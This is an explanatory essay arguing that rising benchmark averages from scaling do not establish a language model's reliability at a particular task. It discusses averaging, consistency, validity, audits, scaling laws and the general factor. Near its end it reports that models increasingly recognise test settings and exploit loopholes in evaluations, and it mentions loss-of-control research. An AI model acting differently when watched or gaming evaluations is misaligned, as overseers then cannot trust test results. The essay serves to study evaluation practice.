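# Why scaling general-purpose language models does not by itself establish reliable performance in specific domains

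## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A general-purpose language model is a program that learns patterns from a large and varied body of text and writes text in reply to what a user types. Its developer offers it for many uses without listing them in advance. The same model may draft a letter, correct a program, summarise a court judgment or suggest how soon somebody with chest pain should see a doctor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results.

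The program contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then refines the network, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The result is a model, such as GPT-5. ChatGPT is a product, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The company that supplies a model or product is its provider. An organization that puts it to a particular use, such as a hospital, law firm or election office, is a deployer.

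Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Performance rises with these quantities regularly enough that researchers have fitted curves to the relationship, called scaling laws. For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since 2025 more of it has come from post-training and from giving models extra computing time for each answer, so size alone now accounts for less of the difference between old and new models.

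### How a score comes about

Much of the evidence that scaled-up models are better comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines GSM8K, a benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning. GSM8K uses word problems from school mathematics as a proxy for that ability, and it counts an answer as right only if it matches the key exactly. The score is the percentage of matches.

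A benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and how that sample is chosen affects what a score can predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Students sit AIME without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions therefore does not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

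Evaluators then average the scores, often in several rounds. MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, covers 57 subjects from law to computer science. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) examines the answers of a large sample of models, nearly all of them community-built variants, subject by subject. On every marketing item, more than half the models answered correctly, while on most abstract algebra items, fewer than half did. The overall MMLU score combines both subjects. Comparisons of whole models add another round of averaging. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages the scores within each benchmark and then averages the benchmarks, weighting each equally.

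A buyer usually wants to know how well a model performs a particular task in a particular domain. A domain is a field of use with its own inputs, standards and consequences of error, such as emergency medicine or tax law. A task is one defined job within a domain, with stated inputs, outputs and users. For example, a task might be to read a patient's typed account of symptoms and tell the patient how soon to seek care.

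### Three claims

Arguments about general-purpose models often run three claims together:

1. Scale raises average performance across many tasks.
2. A large model is therefore reliable at task T, where T is some particular job.
3. A specialised model would do better at T.

There is very good evidence that average performance is rising, and by late 2026 the best models are strong by almost any standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it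 half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The dispute is only over whether a model's reliability at task T follows from its rising average performance. A large model may well be reliable at T, but inferring this from the average requires a further premise, that performance at T follows the average closely enough and reaches a level high enough for the job. Sometimes that premise is true. Researchers have found that a general factor, a single statistical dimension, accounts for much of the difference between models across benchmarks. This is evidence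 for the premise, but the premise still has to be shown for T.

The claim that scaling does not by itself establish reliability in a domain does not imply that specialised models are more reliable. A specialised model is either built for a single domain or is a general model given further training on material from that domain, such as a large set of radiological images. If a general model's average performance does not prove that it is fit for triage, that is no reason to think a medical model is fitter. The medical model may be worse, and it may be just as untested. A hospital that rejects the general model and buys the medical one because of its name is again assuming fitness for triage without adequate evidence.

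### What an average leaves open

Suppose a model takes tests in ten equally weighted domains and scores 97% in nine of them and 57% in the tenth. Its average is (9 × 97 + 57) / 10 = 93%. That figure slightly understates its accuracy in the nine strong domains but greatly overstates it in the tenth, where the model gets 43% of items wrong, not 7%. A rival that scores 92% in every domain would have a lower average but would be a much better choice for a buyer working in the tenth.

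If scaling up the model raises the nine strong domains to 99% and leaves the tenth unchanged, the average rises to 94.8%. Scale has improved average performance, as claimed, but the buyer in the tenth domain has gained nothing.

An average by itself guarantees little about performance in any one domain. A model that averages 93% across ten equally weighted domains could score 100% in nine and 30% in the tenth. The guarantee weakens as more domains enter the average. Across 57 equally weighted subjects, a model could average 93% and still score zero in three. It is reasonable to expect a more even result, but that expectation rests on separate evidence about how models' performance varies between subjects.

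Real benchmarks show milder versions of the same thing. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) sorted the items of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into subdomains and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. Performance was even on some benchmarks and uneven on others. Thinning out items that were too similar left accuracy fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted it substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. So part of the original PubMedQA score reflected which kinds of question happened to be numerous.

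Their results on scale are mixed. Larger models performed more evenly than smaller ones in the Gemma and OLMo families, but less evenly in Qwen and Llama. In the two OLMo models they followed through training, performance became more even as pre-training data increased, after an early dip, which counts in favour of scale.

Their measure of evenness, which runs from 0 to 1, can hide a single bad domain just as an average can. It gives almost no weight to a domain whose score is far from the mean, then takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the remaining weights. For the imaginary model above, nine equal weights remain out of ten, so the result is log 9 / log 10, or about 0.95, which looks very even. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure alongside results for each subdomain.

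A model's performance can also vary widely between tasks within the same domain. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) at the UK Health Security Agency tested eleven models on sixteen public health tasks. On a score that combined missed cases and false alarms, every model got above 80% at identifying restaurant reviews that mention a possible stomach illness, but below 60% at classifying descriptions of contact between people by the rules of an outbreak protocol.

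Those models and percentages are long out of date. More interesting are the two likely reasons for the gap, which the label "public health" does not indicate. The contact task required a model to apply a detailed protocol from the prompt, so general medical knowledge was little help. The descriptions also often dealt with sexual activity, which many developers keep out of their training data.

### Capability and reliability

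Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently a system performs a task acceptably in actual use, including in rare and high-stakes cases. One sound summary of a tax ruling shows that a model has the capability, but a tax adviser who plans to send out such summaries every day without reading them needs reliability.

METR's 27-hour figure measures capability in this sense, because it is the task length at which a model fails half the time.

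Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate capability from consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture, and each model answered each question six times. From the six answers, the researchers computed the chance that at least one of four tries would be right, which indicates capability, and the chance that all four would be right, which indicates consistency. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Its chance of at least one success in four tries is 100%, because any four of the six answers include at least three right ones. Its chance of four successes is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers are all right.

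The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to answer every variant correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strictest score. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%, with refusals accounting for 4.4 points of the loss.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, since any system with an error rate above zero will do worse over sixteen tries than over one. The question set also included only questions on which some model had already failed, so the figures do not show how often these models fail in ordinary use. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% score per try would give about 70% over sixteen. It scored far higher because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. A deployer can find these consistent failures by testing once,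 but finding intermittent ones takes repeated testing. Across all 18 models, the two kinds contributed about equally to the shortfall.

Consistency is only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to add robustness (stable results when the wording or surroundings change), predictability (stated confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Larger models were generally more robust, safer and better at matching their confidence to their actual success, but they were often less consistent from run to run. The study used only two benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 airline tasks, which is a narrow basis for a general law,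 and stronger models have appeared since.

How much reliability is enough depends on the task and on how much harm each error does. A tool that gets nine jobs in ten right can be useful when somebody checks its work but unfit to act alone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most AI agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. In triage, sending a healthy person to hospital wastes an evening, while under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, can kill the patient. An accuracy figure that counts each as one wrong answer does not record this difference.

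### What a test result can support

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. An ability such as clinical reasoning is a construct, meaning that it cannot be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the classical check, which is whether scores on different tests of the same ability agree in a way that distinguishes that ability from others. A medical licensing exam is a poor measure of clinical reasoning to the extent that a model can pass it from memory, which may be possible if the model's training data included the questions.

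External validity is how well a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. A coding test can accurately measure whether a program runs without showing whether a software firm could use it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort into fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

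An audit is a test of an existing product by people independent of its maker. For example, researchers might ask a public chatbot about voter registration and compare its answers with the official rules. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include reviews that an organisation carries out on itself. Auditors test the product as the public gets it, including its filters, which a benchmark run on the bare model does not do. But they usually write the questions themselves, and real voters may word theirs differently or leave out a detail that determines the answer.

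Task-specific validation means testing a complete system on the task, population and workflow for which a deployer will use it, against a standard set in advance. A hospital that wants a chatbot to tell people whether to come to its emergency department would test the version patients will use, with symptom descriptions from the kind of patients it serves. It would decide beforehand how much under-triage it will accept. A high benchmark average is a sensible reason to shortlist a model for such a test.

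## The argument that claims of generality weaken testing

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how people audit AI products, and several groups of co-authors have argued since 2021 that calling a model or a benchmark "general" makes people less likely to test a system on the job it will do. A 2021 paper was about benchmarks, and a 2022 paper was about products already in use.

### The museum with everything in it

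*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a benchmark of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" is a finite collection, assembled for particular reasons, with a name that covers the world. The paper compares such benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book, from which it takes its title. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms follow no plan. One displays things you find on a wall, and another is the Carrot Room. When Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors.

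Early benchmarks had more modest names. In the 1960s and 1970s, buyers ran standard programs on rival computers to decide which to purchase. In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted what became the Common Task Framework. It consisted of public training examples with correct answers, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored their entries. Its first tasks were speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers who used to get results about twice a year could now check an idea every hour. Each test was meant for a practical job, so they could also ask whether the test data resembled that job.

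ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, is one of the paper's two case studies. Its creators said it covered the world of images more comprehensively than any other dataset. They took its categories almost entirely from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose, and the labels range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Other researchers found that searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

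The other case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of text tasks. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and cut them to eight or nine, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. Every task is in English and requires the model to label a sentence or a pair of sentences. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE tests whether what a model learns on one task helps it with the others in the set, but they deny that this amounts to understanding language in general.

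That denial is based on the two ways people can define a task, by describing it in words or by listing inputs with the correct outputs. Speech recognition can be described independently of any dataset, so a critic can check a dataset against that description. "Understanding language" has no agreed description of that kind, so the dataset becomes the definition and there is nothing left to check it against. According to the paper, a bigger dataset would not help, because GLUE also draws on knowledge of the world, which has no limit.

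The finite size of a benchmark is a weaker objection than it sounds. A poll of a thousand voters can represent a country because the pollsters know who the voters are and sample them by a known rule. A "general" benchmark can't do the same, because nobody has defined the population its items come from. Last year's visits to one emergency department are a defined population, and a tester can sample them. Read this way, the argument doesn't count against task-specific benchmarks, which Raji and colleagues recommend. For broader questions they suggest other methods, such as audits, error analysis and purpose-built suites of test items.

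The accuracy needed varies by task. The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff gives the example that 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or better.

### Products that did not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that critics and regulators, as well as sellers, assume a deployed AI system does what its seller claims. They call this the functionality assumption. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines in which few guidelines considered that a system might simply fail. They add that auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but seldom ask whether its predictions about applicants are any good.

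Their evidence comes from a repository of AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalists and others. They kept 283 of more than 800 cases, selecting those in which someone had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted these cases, which date from 2012 to 2021, into four groups and illustrated each group with well-known cases.

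| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction | Inferring criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or omit a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| Post-deployment failures | Real conditions or users differ from what the developers planned for | Google's search engine answered a query about what to do during a seizure with advice on what not to do |
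| Communication failures | Sellers overstate or misdescribe the product | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do, an overstatement that closely fits the argument about benchmarks. When outside researchers compared the system with expert translators and judged sentences in the context of whole documents, they found that the system did not match the translators.

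The 283 cases come from a repository of things that went wrong, which Raji and colleagues then filtered for failures again. Nobody counted the systems that worked, so 283 is not a failure rate. The cases can show that AI products fail in many different ways and that the failures hurt people, but they cannot support the paper's opening sentence, "Deployed AI systems often do not work", if "often" means a large share. Most of the cases also involved face recognition, benefit formulas, tenant screening and self-driving cars rather than language models, though the Google case is one of the exceptions.

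Systems built for a single task have also gone without proper testing, which complicates the argument that claims of generality weaken testing. Michigan's MIDAS program looked for fraud in unemployment claims, and it falsely accused people in more than 20,000 cases. A model from the medical software company Epic predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before outside researchers found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated outside the settings where it was developed. Both products had a defined task and would have been easy to test, so the lack of a defined task can't explain why they weren't tested properly. Generality can at most make an existing habit of poor testing worse, by removing the obvious test.

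### From a broad claim to an untested use

Put together, the two papers imply a chain of causes with four links, though neither sets it out in this form:

1. The provider offers a model for any use, so there is no defined task from which to write a test.
2. Having no task to report on, the provider reports scores on broad benchmarks.
3. Deployers take those scores as proof that the model is fit for their job.
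4. Nobody tests the model on that job before people rely on it.

A claim that a model is "useful for almost anything" doesn't specify a task to test. A test needs specified inputs, a standard for acceptable answers and a limit on errors, and the claim supplies none of these. This step in the argument rests on reasoning, which is sound but applies only to the provider. A hospital that wants a triage assistant knows what the assistant is for and can write the missing specification itself.

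*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compiles the benchmarks in the headline tables of five recent release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, as a record of what developers treat as important evidence of capability. Some of those benchmarks are close to real work. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, tests whether a model can repair faults in actual software. Other benchmarks have prompted larger claims. Raji, Bender and colleagues record that in January 2021 Microsoft's model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and the company called this an "important milestone toward general AI".

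Commercial pressure also affects the scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. The paper also recounts how OpenAI promoted its o3 model with results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and kept the partnership quiet until o3 came out. None of this proves that claims of generality cause weaker testing. Providers may publish broad scores because they have no specific task to test for, or because broad scores are easy to compare and make good advertising.

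The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people treat benchmark scores as proof that a model is fit for use. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it: eight in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. Almost everyone used scores to compare models. A bad score could rule a model out, but in product and policy work a good one was seldom enough for a decision. One software developer said of decisions based on benchmarks, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch". Another interviewee described getting very nervous when colleagues called a product launchable because of a benchmark. Several interviewees were building their own tests.

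So the people in the study mostly did not make the mistake that the chain attributes to deployers. But they were an unusual group, since nearly all were technical specialists, and Hardy and colleagues found them through professional networks, social media and referrals. A small law firm or a county election office buying a subscription may reason quite differently, and we cannot learn how from these 19 interviews.

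Some of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees did test the actual use, so the claim that no one does is false. One chief technology officer, who knew of no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, had the company check outputs by hand. Reviews of published evaluations do find that few look at the people and settings involved, but these reviews miss tests that companies keep private. The Epic case shows that wide use can follow limited testing, but it does not show that broad benchmark scores were the reason.

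None of these studies follows a single purchase through all four links, so the chain is a plausible account of how a general-purpose model can be used for a job without being tested for it. The evidence is good for the second link and mixed for the third and fourth. How often this happens is unknown.

### The argument moves to language models

The argument reached governments in May 2024 through the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), by 75 experts with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Its passage on "product functionality issues" repeats the four families of failure. Raji belonged to the report's writing group, so the passage gives the same argument a much larger audience but should not count as independent confirmation.

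OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates. According to the interim report, confidence in that result led some lawyers to adopt the model for their work, where errors such as inaccurate citations had severe professional consequences. This is the closest example in this literature to a broad score leading to an untested use, although motives are hard to establish and a lawyer may try a chatbot simply because a colleague did. A later analysis ranked GPT-4 substantially lower when it compared the model only with people who had passed at their first attempt. But even a genuine place in the top 10% would have been little evidence of whether the model invents citations, because a bar exam does not test the ability to find real cases in a legal database.

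The interim report also states the claim about generality more carefully than the earlier papers. It says that general-purpose tools are harder to vet for deployment than narrower ones because their unsuitable uses are hard to define and restrict, though "substantial progress on restricting use cases is feasible". It accepts that gains in general capability may fix some failures, including the trouble with negation that led to the seizure answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a successor to the interim report, calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice.

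Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, made the same argument about chatbots and similar products. In 2021 "general" was mostly a claim about benchmarks, but by 2025 it described the products, which companies designed to be open-ended. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to specify what a test should measure, and that testers drift towards vague targets such as "general intelligence". Testing is also harder because the same input can produce different outputs, and because some harms, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, may develop only over many conversations. Benchmarks still inform release decisions, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy.

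Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example of how to replace a vague target. Testers can check a model's outputs for factual accuracy, but finding out whether people believe a false output requires a study with users. How the falsehood then spreads depends on the platforms and institutions around the model, so researchers have to study those too. Weidinger and colleagues also want experience with models in use to inform early tests, an approach they borrow from the testing of drugs, cars and aircraft. For example, if programmers keep misreading AI-written code that runs correctly, the next test should score how readable the code is as well as whether it works.

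### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thinks even this kind of official concern starts from the wrong assumption. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) replies to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that deals with hazards arising from machines, people and procedures together. On this view, only a whole system in its setting can be safe or unsafe, so testing a model by itself, however thoroughly, cannot establish safety.

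Dobbe uses "reliability" narrowly, to mean how dependably a component does its own job, and argues that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A highly accurate face-recognition system is reliable but dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

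Dobbe's argument about generality draws on what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel and concrete limit what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such limits, so developers keep adding to it. The worst problems arise when nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, rejects the belief that bigger models are better (citing Varoquaux and colleagues, among others), and concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe recommends building simpler systems for many safety-critical settings.

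The point about whole systems improves on the earlier papers by making clear that a deployer has to test the model together with its users, its instructions and whatever happens when it is wrong. But the claim of an oxymoron does not follow. A fallible weather forecast can be part of a safe flight, and a fallible general-purpose model can be part of a safe service if somebody designs the checks around it. Simplicity does not guarantee safety either. Idaho's assistance formula was far simpler than any language model, and it still cut people's support based on bad data.

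### How the argument has aged

Since 2021, models have become far better at applying what they learned to new tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models can now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts, and answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts do, none of which they could do reliably three years earlier. The same kind of model does all of these tasks. Raji, Bender and colleagues did not claim that such transfer was impossible, though they cited warnings that learning from text alone was a limited approach. But their conclusion that the benchmarks of the time offered no meaningful measure of general capabilities now looks too strong.

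Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, supply evidence for both sides. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same capability label, such as "reasoning", rank models more alike than benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". Except for summarisation, the labels made little difference. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial release reports, so buyers may mistake a measure of reasoning for a measure of fairness.

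This supports the 2021 complaint about labels, but it is also what one would expect if a general factor drove most of the scores, a possibility that Desai and colleagues leave open. In that case, broad benchmarks do measure something general, even if their names are wrong. However, the correlations Desai and colleagues report compare rankings, which don't show whether a model meets a required standard, so the model that ranks first on every benchmark may still under-triage too many patients.

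A worse problem with the 2022 paper is that Raji, Kumar and colleagues called the fear that people might lose control of highly capable AI "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work at all before it can work too well. The concern was not premature, since major developers were testing for loss of control within three years. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave loss of control its own section. It judged existing systems incapable of it, described expert opinion as sharply divided, and recorded modest advances in relevant abilities such as autonomous planning. The 2026 edition again found that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

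The mistake was to treat "AI" as a single thing that either works or does not. The 2026 edition reports that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that leading systems still fail at some basic tasks. A model can be alarmingly good at one job and unfit for another, so it is consistent to fear its strengths and complain about its failures. Applying the paper's own standard, which is to ask what a product actually does, would have led to the same view.

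After these corrections, the remaining claim is about who has to supply the evidence. Wide transfer is a good reason to try a model at a job nobody listed, but the deployer still won't know how often the model will make errors in that job or which errors will do the most harm. Somebody has to define the job before either can be measured, and a provider that sells to everyone has not done so.

As models become more capable, deployers have a new reason to test them in ordinary use, one that the 2022 paper did not foresee. The 2026 edition reports that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour on a test that a model can recognise is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of how the model will behave in use, even when the test is well designed.

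## What scaling curves and benchmark correlations show

A scaling law predicts how well a language model will guess the next piece of a text, given the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. The standard form, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so lower is better. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is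 not perfectly predictable. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller training runs.

A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. If a is 0.3, a model ten times as large has half the size-related loss, and one a hundred times as large has a quarter. The returns diminish predictably, so a developer can use cheap training runs to forecast the result of an expensive one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* attributes much of the growth in AI investment in the 2020s to faith in such forecasts.

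### An average over the training text

The law predicts the loss on text of the same kind as the training data, so the commonest kinds of text dominate it. Suppose that writing about tax law makes up 0.1% of the text. Total loss could then fall from 2.00 to 1.90 while the loss on tax law rose from 3.0 to 3.5:

| Text | Share | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
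| Everything else | 99.9% | 1.999 | 1.898 |
| All text | 100% | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The deterioration in tax law adds only 0.0005 to the total, far too little for anyone to notice on a scaling curve.

In practice, losses on different kinds of text usually fall together. A tax ruling shares its grammar, much of its vocabulary and many of its patterns of argument with other writing, so a model that gets better at other writing will normally get better at tax rulings too. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides weak evidence of this. Its main result, for models whose weights anyone can download, was much the same whether the models were tested on code, web pages or a mixture of training text. A likelier problem than the one in the table is that loss falls more slowly in one domain than in the rest, perhaps because little of that domain's writing is public.

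### From loss to correct answers

A lower loss within the domain still doesn't guarantee correct answers. In a 300-word summary of case law, the name of the leading case may take up only a few tokens, so a model can lower its loss by predicting the rest of the text better and still name the wrong case. Benchmark scores can also stay flat and then jump while loss falls steadily, if the benchmark counts only exact matches. A model gets no credit as the right answer moves from its tenth choice to its second, then full credit when that answer becomes its first choice.

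*Quantifying construct validity* fits a curve of score against model size for each of 19 reasoning tasks, using a large collection of openly available models. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on the best-predicted task, finding a one-letter change that makes a name funny. It explained 12% on the worst-predicted task, working out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements about who lies. The curves leave out the amount of training data and post-training, so a fuller account of each model would presumably predict scores better. But a buyer who knows only that one model is larger than another knows rather little about how they compare on a given task.

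### The general factor

A model's scores on other benchmarks are a much better guide than its size, and they supply the best evidence that models are general. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (Epoch's notes transpose these two medians in one place, and give the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.)

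If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about three times in four. At 0.79, this happens about four times in five, so knowing that the second benchmark belongs to the same category improves the prediction only slightly.

Because of this agreement, Epoch can put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch combines 41 benchmarks and estimates the difficulty of each from models tested on more than one. A model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that an earlier version with 39 benchmarks closely reproduced the individual scores from each model's single index number.

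That post also used principal component analysis to look for differences between models that the single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and had a positive weight on every benchmark. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step computer work and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

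Other researchers have found a similar leading dimension. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used the largest sample, 591 models on twelve tests, in 2024. Three papers from 2026 found it again with newer models: Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, covering 156 models on ten benchmarks.

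| Analysis | Data | Share of variation on the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the general factor's usual share in human intelligence tests at 40–60%. The shares in the table depend on which models and tests each analysis included, so they are not estimates of a single quantity, but every analysis found that one dimension matters far more than any other. This gives good grounds for expecting a model's performance on a new task to roughly follow its average.

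It is less clear what that dimension consists of. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence". The Epoch post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

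In the deep world, a county election office benefits when models improve at mathematics, whereas in the contingent world it benefits only if somebody has trained the model on questions like its own. The post takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training may itself transfer widely. Testing models on tasks unlike any in their training data could settle the matter, but outsiders do not know what the data contain and so cannot identify such tasks.

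### Subjects and jobs that depart from it

The general factor fits some subjects much better than others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* compares the ranking of 4,272 models in each of 56 MMLU subjects with their ranking on an estimated general factor. The rank correlation was almost exactly 1 for clinical knowledge and 0.99 for professional law and professional medicine, but 0.70 for "global facts" and 0.44 for college mathematics. The method pulls each subject's estimate towards the general factor, which partly explains the figures near 1. But raw accuracy scores agree nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.92 between pairs of subjects.

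On about a fifth of the questions, 2,589 in all, the fitted model showed no tendency for generally stronger models to do better, which is more worrying for a deployer. On average, the relation was slightly negative. These questions were hard, with 17% of answers correct, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some probably have faulty answer keys, and others may mislead better models more often. They clustered in subjects that included virology, college chemistry and professional law, so a subject that follows the general trait almost perfectly can still contain many questions that do not. Most of the models tested were small community-made variants, so the pattern may be weaker among today's best models.

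MMLU is a set of exam questions, but buyers usually care more about how well a model does work tasks. In August 2026, Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as customer service in banking, measure anything that eight academic and technical benchmarks do not. The data covered 96 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting.

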